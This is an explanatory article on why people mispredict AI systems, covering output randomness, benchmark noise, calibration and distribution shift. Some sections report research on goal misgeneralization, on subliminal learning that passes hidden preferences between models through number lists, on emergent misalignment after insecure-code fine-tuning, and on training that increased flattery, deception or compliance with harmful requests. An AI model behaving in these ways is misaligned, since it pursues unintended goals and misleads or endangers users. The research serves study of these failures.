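# Why People Mispredict What AI Systems Will Do

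## What it means to mispredict an AI system

People make predictions about AI systems whenever they use, buy, build or regulate them. A student decides whether to trust a chatbot with a homework problem. A company plans its hiring around what it expects the next generation of coding software to do. Many of these predictions turn out wrong, and writers in computer science, philosophy and psychology have proposed causes, including changes in the kind of task a system is given and people's habit of expecting machines to act like humans.

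Testing those causes requires measuring how wrong a prediction was. This is difficult because many AI systems give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and it would be unfair to blame forecasters for failing to predict random variation. Misprediction is the part of a forecaster's error that goes beyond the randomness of the system's output. A forecaster is anyone who states a prediction about an AI system, including users, researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public.

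### How developers train a language model

Most of the evidence concerns language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. A language model contains a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths, called weights, store what the model has learned. Programmers do not write rules into them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that an automatic procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes in training.

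In the first and largest stage, pre-training, the model's task is usually to predict the next token. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of "The quick brown fox". The model receives these words and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of "jumps". Then the model receives the same words with "jumps" added, and training raises the probability of "over". Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more.

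Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the examples used in supervised fine-tuning as instructions paired with responses. The procedure is still next-token prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own answers, and training rewards those that people prefer or, in fields such as mathematics, those that are correct. Much recent progress has come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before the final answer.

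AI products usually contain more than a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as browsing the web or editing files. Developers can change any part of a product after release, so a forecaster who learned how it behaved in spring may be predicting a different system in autumn.

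### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Once trained, the model still only assigns probabilities to tokens. Software has to pick one, add it to the text and run the model again for the next. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes, the software usually picks at random, weighted by those probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often, and one different token early in an answer can change the rest of the answer.

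Models often give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero, although in theory the answer should be the same every time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

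Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article by Horace He, traces the remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it returns 0 instead of 0.1. A server handles users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and affects the order of the sums, so other people's traffic changes the last digits of the probabilities. This usually has no effect on the text, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one ranks higher. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such variation matters for tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all for those near 0 or 1.

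He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With rewritten routines whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test, such routines took 42 seconds to do work that the standard software did in 26. For an ordinary user, who cannot see the server's load, the variation is effectively random.

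Both birthplaces are correct, and differently worded answers can both pass, but success also varies between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each, at temperature zero where the model offered that setting (reasoning models do not). Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs, and this held for models released as late as mid-2026. Larger models were frequently no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task.

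### What a benchmark score says about a system

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. One was GAIA, and the part they ran has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. A system's score is normally the share of tasks it passes, and this is often all a forecaster knows about the system.

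Benchmark scores are a rough measure of performance. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions, and Wang (2025) calculates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a model scoring 50% on it has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Under the simplest comparison, two models' scores must differ by about 11 points to pass the usual test of significance. Answer keys also contain mistakes. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, and when Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the agents' stated confidence matched their results better. A human forecaster can likewise look overconfident for expecting a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

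Even an accurate benchmark score may not predict how well a system does ordinary work. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which benchmark results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

### Four things people predict

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes making the prediction of AI systems its own research field. It covers predictions ranging from the result of one user's query to the direction of AI as a whole several years ahead. Within that range, it helps to separate four things people try to predict.

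A forecaster may try to predict a single output, meaning the answer a model will give to a particular prompt. This makes most sense when only a few answers are possible. It rarely works for open-ended text. In the Feynman test, the most common completion appeared 78 times in 1,000, so a forecaster who predicted it word for word would still have been wrong 92% of the time.

Predicting whether a model will succeed at a task requires less knowledge than predicting what it will write. For example, a person can reasonably expect a model to solve an equation that they could not solve themselves.

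Other predictions are about a tendency, such as how often a model will refuse a certain kind of request or whether it usually prefers a safe option to a gamble. A single run provides little evidence of a tendency, so the experimenter has to collect many answers before scoring the prediction.

All of these predictions are scored against one existing system, which the experimenter can run again. Predictions about the abilities of future systems are scored against a trend. A forecaster might say that some model will reach a given benchmark score by a given date, but nobody can rerun the year to find out how much of the result was luck. A forecaster's errors are also correlated. Someone who misjudges the general pace of progress will tend to miss on many benchmarks in the same direction, so twenty wrong answers may come from one mistake. Both problems make the records of expert forecasters harder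 to interpret than an experiment with a thousand repeatable prompts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts stated as probabilities can be right or wrong by degrees. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, the system passes about 80% of the tasks to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance of success. The Brier score measures forecast error as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

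Take a model that passes 60% of a certain class of tasks, and a forecaster who gives it a 90% chance on each. When the model passes, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. When it fails, the squared difference is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33.

A forecaster who says 60% scores

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

If every task in the class really is a 60% chance, no forecaster can expect to beat 0.24, because that part of the score comes from the system's own randomness. The remaining 0.09 is misprediction, and it equals the square of the gap between the stated and true probabilities, (0.9 − 0.6)². *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same point with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, on which a perfect forecaster still scores 0.21.

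The raw score can therefore mislead. Someone who scores 0.24 on these tasks has made no avoidable error, yet hardly beats someone who says 50% for every task. Small samples mislead even more. On any single task the model is more likely to pass than fail, and when it passes, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.16. The better forecaster comes out reliably ahead only over many tasks.

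The example assumes that the system has the same chance of success on every task, but very different systems can average 60%. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems whose performance all averages 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog gets thicker, so a forecaster who knows the road or the weather can predict these two quite well. For two of the others, neither road nor fog gives a simple rule for predicting performance.

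The same thing can happen with the 60% model. Suppose that out of ten tasks it always passes four, never passes two, and passes the other four half the time. A forecaster who knew the rate for each task would score zero on the six tasks with certain outcomes and 0.25 on each of the others, for an average of 0.10. The forecaster who says 60% every time still scores 0.24 and is still perfectly calibrated, but 0.14 of that score is now avoidable. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. For the forecaster who says 90%, the score of 0.33 consists of 0.10 from chance, 0.14 from treating unlike tasks alike, and 0.09 from getting the average wrong. This forecaster's misprediction is therefore at least 0.09.

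Only repeated runs can show which case applies. Wang splits the variation in a model's results into two parts, one from differences between questions and one from the model answering the same question differently. Their balance depends on the settings. In comparisons of pairs of models on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code, the first part dominated at temperature 0.2 and the second at 0.8. An experimenter who runs each task once cannot separate the two, and may attribute to chance results that a better-informed forecaster could have predicted.

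### Why surprise is weak evidence

People are easily surprised, even by chance, yet much of what they say about the unpredictability of AI rests on a model having done something nobody expected. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked people to guess the number of heads in ten coin flips and counted a guess as correct if it came within one. Even the best possible guess, five, misses about a third of the time. People whose guesses missed still rated their surprise at 4.2 on a seven-point scale, against 2.6 for people whose guesses were correct.

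People are then more likely to remember the surprises. *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory*, a 2021 review, describes several experiments in which people better remembered facts and events that violated their expectations. A user who can recall ten bizarre failures of a chatbot has probably forgotten hundreds of dull, correct answers, and without those the user cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with any expectation.

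Users also can't reliably remember what they expected. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022), participants judged how likely the possible outcomes of a scenario were, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. They then learned the outcome and judged again as if they did not know it. The average probability they gave the actual outcome rose from 50% to 63%, even though the researchers had explained the bias to them beforehand. Hindsight bias makes an event seem more foreseeable than it was, while selective memory makes surprises seem more common than they were. There is no reason to expect these distortions to cancel out, so a probability written down before the outcome is a much more reliable record of what the user expected than a later recollection.

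The evidence is mixed on whether surprise corrects people over time. When Moore and Schatz had people guess strangers' weights from photographs, the guessers were 66% confident of being within ten pounds but were right 36% of the time. In one follow-up experiment, being surprised in one round had no detectable effect on confidence in the next, while in another it lowered confidence slightly.

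## Five proposed causes and how to tell them apart

Five proposed causes of misprediction are distribution shift, computational irreducibility, logical uncertainty, anthropomorphic expectation and scale effects. They come from separate literatures, and no established theory connects them. To be useful, each needs a test that could produce evidence against it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from, or a forecaster saw it handle, and the cases it now meets. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave pictures of simple shapes to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models counted reliably when a picture contained one type of shape, such as triangles, but often failed when it mixed several types. A forecaster who had seen only the unmixed pictures would expect the models to do better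 on mixed pictures than they did. If shift is the cause, showing this forecaster some results on mixed pictures should shrink the error, while showing the same number of extra results on unmixed pictures should not. The second condition is needed because results on mixed pictures will correct almost any mistake about them, whatever its cause.

Sometimes no such results exist. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) discusses researchers who use a language model to simulate people. They can test the model on facts they have already collected, but a model that does well on those often does not do as well on the fact they lack, even within one dataset.

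A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome with much less computation than running it. Because this cause lies in the computation itself, even experts should mispredict the system if they have much less computation than it does. The claim is easier to refute than to confirm. One method that predicts well with little computation would refute it for that kind of question, but a hundred failed methods would not confirm it, because someone could still find a shortcut later.

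Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts a forecaster already has, because working it out takes more computation than the forecaster can do. For example, someone who has the complete code of a simple chess program may still be unsure which move it will play. If their predictions improve with more time to think but no new information, logical uncertainty caused part of the original error. If they can improve only by going through about as many steps as the program does, the process is also irreducible.

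Anthropomorphic expectation means predicting an AI system's behaviour from how a person would behave in its place. The cause lies in the comparison with people, and the errors should lean toward the human norm. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, give a formula for this. If *h* is the average human choice and *y* is the AI's choice, they write people's average prediction as

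*h* + *r*(*y* − *h*),

where *r* is between 0 and 1. At 1, people predict the AI correctly on average. At 0, they expect it to choose like the average person. Suppose that people give away 20 of their 100 tokens, the AI gives away 50, and people predict that it will give away 26. Then *r* is 6/30, or 0.2. In every decision problem where they made the comparison, He and colleagues found that the average prediction was closer to the human average than to the AI's choice.

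A low *r* can also occur when people with no idea what an AI will do guess near the middle of the scale and the human average happens to be there too. The formula can't detect anthropomorphic expectation when the AI chooses as people do, because the forecaster then gets the right answer.

A scale effect is a change in behaviour that comes with more computation, data or parameters. It causes errors when a forecaster extrapolates from smaller models to a larger one, and those errors should disappear once someone measures the larger model. But measuring any new model improves predictions about it, so the improvement doesn't show that scale caused the errors. Testing for that requires models that differ in size and little else.

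### Cases where the causes overlap

Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems have reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. Anthropomorphic expectation seems the obvious reason people find this surprising, since a person who can solve olympiad problems can also count objects, but distribution shift could produce the same surprise.

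*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and vision-language models count the parts of things in pictures. It used 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal version and one with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. People saw each picture for a few seconds and got 98.9% of the normal ones and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. The human figures are somewhat high because they come from a majority vote of 25 people per picture, which hides individual mistakes. Even so, a 48-point gap on the altered pictures is very large for a task this easy.

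The experimenters did not ask anyone to predict the models' answers, but we can work out what different forecasters would have said. A forecaster who judged by human performance would expect about 97% accuracy on the altered pictures, and one who had watched the models count parts in normal pictures would expect about 92%. Both are far too high, so we can't tell from an overestimate which mistake the forecaster made.

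Pictures of symbols could separate the two. The models got only 66% of normal symbols right, and 54% of altered ones. Someone who based their prediction on the models' record with normal symbols would expect about 66% on the altered ones. If people find symbols as easy as the other pictures, someone who based it on human performance would still expect a score in the nineties.

Irreducibility explains little here. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they gave the usual number, such as two for a rabbit's ears, 77% of the time, so a forecaster could predict most of the wrong answers without a computer. Knowing how the picture had changed would improve the forecast further. The models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time when the experimenters had removed a part, compared with 22–36% when the experimenters had added one.

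Larger models did better on altered pictures in most of the open model families that Alzahrani and colleagues tested, but worse in the Gemma-3 family. Anyone who extrapolated from the other families to Gemma-3 would have got the direction wrong. The main results come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. Switching it on in four of them raised accuracy on altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points, which leaves most of the gap in place.

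Users can also reason in the opposite direction and conclude from the miscounted ears that the model is bad at mathematics. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people treat an AI's failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence about its overall performance. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) found consistent patterns in how people generalise from the questions a model gets right or wrong.

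Reading analog clocks is a better case for separating the causes, because here two of them produce errors in opposite directions. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model on the ClockBench test initially scored 13.3%, compared with 89.1% for people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a later top score of 50.1%. A forecaster who expected that later model to match people would have been about 39 points too high, and one who relied on the older result would have been about 37 points too low.

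The low forecast looks like a scale error because measuring the newer model corrects it, but the two scores can't establish that size made the difference, since newer models also differ from older ones in their training data and methods. The scores do show how quickly a forecaster's knowledge goes out of date. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 consistently solved many image problems that the best models had failed to solve a year earlier, although their geometric reasoning was still about as good as a young child's.

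A system's answer is irreducible if the only way to predict it is, in effect, to run the system. A forecaster who is merely logically uncertain could work out the answer more quickly but hasn't done so yet. Suppose a forecaster has to predict a language model's answer to 17 × 24. A large model performs billions of arithmetic operations to produce each token, but a good model will answer 408, which the forecaster can work out in a few steps. They are logically uncertain until they finish the multiplication, but they never need to run the model. If a weak model gets the answer wrong, however, there may be no quick way to work out which wrong number it will give. The same system can therefore be easy to predict on one question and irreducible on another, so it makes little sense to call a whole system irreducible.

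### Explanations outside the five

Forecasters may mispredict an AI system because they lack facts about it. Bengio et al. point out that developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves. Experimenters also withhold information. For example, He et al. did not tell participants which model they were predicting. Researchers could test this explanation by giving some forecasters the missing facts and seeing whether they predict better than the rest. He et al. found that participants with more experience of AI predicted no more accurately. This is weak evidence against ignorance as the main problem, because even experienced participants didn't know which model was in the experiment.

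Developers may also have changed the system since the forecaster last used it. Someone who has kept old prompts and answers can check for unannounced changes by rerunning each prompt several times.

Ambiguous or faulty questions can make a good forecaster look wrong, and so can mistaken answer keys. Stanford HAI cites a review of benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% on MMLU Math to 42% on GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. Experimenters can have independent checkers remove the bad questions, then score the predictions again.

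Finally, people don't always state what they believe. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that commercial stakes and crowded academic venues encourage researchers to overstate what AI has achieved. They also show that impressive-looking results are easy to find. Other researchers had recovered a world map from the internal activity of a trained language model and presented it as evidence that the model had learned such a map. Altmeyer and colleagues recovered a crude map from a small, untrained network after feeding it data about countries that included rough coordinates.

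Other incentives favour caution. An official can expect more blame for approving a faulty medical system than for delaying a good one, so they may publicly predict worse performance than they privately expect. Paying people for accuracy reduces both problems. In a study by He and colleagues, participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the AI's average choice, so they had little reason to sound bold or careful.

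### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, offers an earlier breakdown. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, wanted to explain why confident predictions about AI keep failing. One example was Elon Musk's 2019 prediction that Tesla would have more than a million fully self-driving cars a year later. Mitchell blames four mistaken beliefs:

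- Success on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence.
- Tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines, and tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines.
- A program that people describe with words such as "learn" or "understand" has the human ability those words refer to.
- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer could match it without a body.

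The beliefs about difficulty and about words are both forms of anthropomorphic expectation. In discussing the belief about words, Mitchell draws on the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince themselves that the program understood anything.

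The belief about narrow tasks is closer to distribution shift, since the forecaster moves from tasks a system has done to tasks it hasn't. The belief about the brain relates to scale, because Mitchell quotes researchers who expected human-level understanding to arrive once hardware caught up with the brain. The paper also mentions that AI systems make unpredictable errors in situations unlike their training data, but doesn't count this among the four fallacies. It doesn't discuss irreducibility or logical uncertainty.

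A larger omission is that the four fallacies explain only why people expect too much of AI. Mitchell listed "carrying on a conversation" among the hardest challenges for machines, and within a few years chatbots could converse on almost any subject. Someone who took that list seriously in 2021 would have expected too little of AI, and avoiding all four fallacies would not have prevented the mistake.

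*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a forum post from soon after the paper appeared, raised a related objection, arguing that GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, was already fairly general and that methods developed for one game had carried over quickly to others. The reviewer accepted the point about easy and hard tasks but thought AI researchers had already learned to allow for it. The argument about the body seemed weakest to the reviewer, because even if the body adds to the brain's computing power, developers could make up the difference with larger computers. Later progress supports the reviewer's view on generality, since models that began by predicting text now write software and solve olympiad problems.

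The miscounted ears support Mitchell's view, and *Jagged Intelligence*, a later essay by Mitchell in The Yale Review, addresses this kind of unevenness. In people, skill at one task is often a good guide to skill at similar tasks, but the essay argues that this does not hold for AI. It also puts more weight on distribution shift. GPT-4, for example, did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, probably because the earlier problems were in its training data. A forecaster who had seen only the earlier scores would have expected too much of it on new problems, even without comparing it to people.

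## Distribution shift between the cases observed and the cases met

A model's accuracy depends on the questions it gets as well as on the model. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that question *x* comes up, and *c*(*x*) for the model's chance of answering it correctly. The expected accuracy is the sum over all possible questions:

*A* = Σ *p*(*x*) *c*(*x*).

If the questions start to arrive with different probabilities *q*(*x*), accuracy changes by Σ [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)] *c*(*x*), although nobody has touched the model.

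Suppose a model gets 98% of common cases right and 60% of rare ones. When rare cases make up 10% of the mix, its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 94.2%.

When they make up half, its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 79%.

A forecaster who knows only the first total will guess 15 points too high for the new mix. One who knows both rates and the new mix can calculate the new total correctly, but forecasters usually know least about the rare cases. A test of 100 cases from the first mix contains about ten rare ones, so the 60% estimate for them has a standard error of about 15 points. That alone makes the forecast for the new mix uncertain by about 8 points. If the test contained no rare cases, the forecaster has no estimate of their rate to use in the calculation.

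The right answer can also change while the questions stay the same. A model that correctly named a country's prime minister last year may get the same question wrong after an election. Here *p* is unchanged and *c* falls. Statisticians call this concept shift, whereas a change in the inputs is called covariate shift. Reweighting helps only with covariate shift, because after a concept shift the old results are out of date.

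### Different rules that fit the same training data

Good performance on one set of cases doesn't show what a system will do on others, because several rules can give the same results on the cases it has seen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the right end, so "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and nobody could tell from the training levels which rule an agent had learned.

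The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues the wrong goal there. Similarly, agents trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else.

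The score alone can hide this, because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find them anywhere. The maze agents needed more variety, and kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training.

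Sometimes the training data don't determine which behaviour would be correct. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A forecaster who had watched every training run would have no good reason to expect colour to matter more than shape.

Language models can also look alike on familiar cases and differ on new ones. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. All 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the benchmark used for training, but only three did so on 18 experiments held out of training.

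### A preference passed on through lists of numbers

Anyone who looked at the CoinRun training levels could have noticed that the coin was always in the same place. A reader would find no such clue in the training data for subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. Experimenters instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the cat.

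How often a student model picks up its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose "rank" limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. A fully fine-tuned student named the cat 3% of the time, while a rank-1 student did so 87% of the time. One might expect the opposite, because developers often use such restrictions to limit unwanted changes.

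Even specialists have disagreed about the pattern. A few months earlier, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. When Feng and colleagues tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. They also found that full fine-tuning can pass on the preference, but needs far more data. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore seems too dismissive, although it is certainly fragile.

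The transfer of a preference from a teacher model to a student model is fragile partly because it depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not much above the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tested the student only with an empty prompt would badly underestimate how often it would mention wolves under the training prompt.

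Someone who had read only about the successes could make the opposite mistake. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher in this way produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models and failed for more complex ideas such as "AI is superior to humans".

Part of the explanation is that the teacher and student start with the same weights. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying et al., 2026) analyses a simpler version in which the teacher is a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits. The teacher also has spare outputs that play no part in this task. A student with the same starting weights learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on random noise, yet it gets better at recognising digits.

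Let *g* be the gradient of the teacher's error on a digit, the direction in which changing the digit outputs would raise the error fastest. For a single small step of training, Li and colleagues show that copying the spare outputs changes the student's digit outputs by about

−*k* *M* *M*ᵀ *g*,

where *k* is a positive number and *M* is a matrix that describes how the two sets of outputs depend on the weights they share. The resulting change in error is about −*k*|*M*ᵀ*g*|², which is never positive. Copying the spare outputs therefore moves the student toward correct digits or leaves it where it was. The guarantee holds only for this idealised step, and over many steps other influences can weaken it. A forecaster who knew the result would have reason to expect some transfer between a teacher and student with the same starting weights, but it wouldn't tell them whether a language model will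 name the cat 3% or 87% of the time.

### Small changes in wording

Users word the same request differently. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2025) tested 46 models on 541 prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and on nine variants of each prompt. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. Some variants reword the request, some add a compatible formatting instruction, and others change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words. Each prompt and its variants form a group, and the paper's measure, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which a model passes all ten.

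GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten prompts in only 78.4% of groups (its reliable@10 score). Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest model, scored 58.0% and 22.2%. Some models also ranked differently on the two measures. Gemma-3-27B was 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and seventh on reliable@10.

Drops like these can occur even if no variant is harder than the original, because passing all ten prompts is harder than passing one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in about 66% of groups. It did better than that because its failures clustered in certain groups. Its average pass rate over all the prompts could be from about 80% to 98%. A prediction of 96% accuracy on a typical variant may therefore have been nearly right, but predicting that the model would handle every variant of a task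 it had passed once would have been wrong about a fifth of the time.

The kind of change also mattered. GPT-5 passed the original and all three variants in 90.4% of groups when the variants were rewordings, 88.7% when they changed details, and 86.5% when they added instructions.

Irrelevant information can do more damage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passage was typically 37 words in a problem of about 226. Half the prompts also asked for an explanation, and each model answered every version five times. Across 45,402 scored answers, the irrelevant passage cut accuracy from 58.7% to about 46%.

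Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage. The other improved by 0.2 points, and the largest drop was 27.3 points. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell about as much as that of the rest, from 66.5% to 55.1%. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the runs were repeated, but the study covers only one subject, and the effect may differ in law or programming.

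When prompts asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the stated reasoning 86% of the time without the irrelevant passage and 85% with it. A user who judges a model by whether its reasoning supports its answer would therefore have little warning, and would expect the passage to cause almost no loss of accuracy.

### Tests and ordinary use

Real requests may include a page of background that exam problems leave out, which is one source of the evaluation gap. Other sources include differences in task length, language and the share of unusual cases. Users also choose which questions to ask a model, so their questions are rarely a random sample.

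A model with a very high test score can still fail often on a particular kind of question. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) corrected or removed faulty questions in samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of which developers had stopped using because models scored around 90–95%. Faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent failures on most of the benchmarks, but models still made genuine errors. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several of the leading models of early 2025 named the first event more than 85% of the time. Such questions are too small a part of a benchmark to affect the total score much, but they could be most of what someone asks when using a model to put events in order.

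### How much of the error is the forecaster's

A fall in accuracy is a misprediction only if somebody expected it to hold up. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Akimitsu asked anyone to predict their results. Shi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that one irrelevant sentence could sharply reduce models' accuracy on school arithmetic, so a well-read forecaster should have expected Akimitsu to find some loss, though perhaps not 12 points.

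In another case, people stated their expectations before learning the result. *Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it behave badly on a wide range of unrelated requests. Giving the insecure code a harmless purpose, such as a computer security class, prevented this. Before releasing the paper, the team showed AI safety researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, according to a post by co-author Owain Evans quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). Because they answered before they knew the outcome, hindsight can't explain their answers. But they rated surprise rather than giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

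Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, collected probabilities from AI systems rather than people. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a particular fault, such as flattery or deception. They measured how well the forecasts separated cases where the fault increased from cases where it did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Leading models that only read a description and 100 training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

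A more structured forecaster scored 0.80. It used one model to search the dataset for harmful patterns, then a simple formula to combine the findings with how often each fault had appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the target model already was to it. Its Brier score was 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for a forecaster who answered 22% every time, which is roughly how often the fault increased in the test cases. Much of the uncertainty remained, but the structured forecaster used only information available before training, so part of the simpler forecasters' error was avoidable. Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, so the forecasts may be less useful for open conversation.

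Observing similar systems can predict a model's behavior better than reasoning about the shift. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models toward each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured the effect on the other traits. Results from two of the models had a rank correlation of 0.71 with results from the third. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, made without seeing any results, reached only about 0.35. Some effects would have been hard to guess. For example, training for cooperation made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

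### When performance carries over

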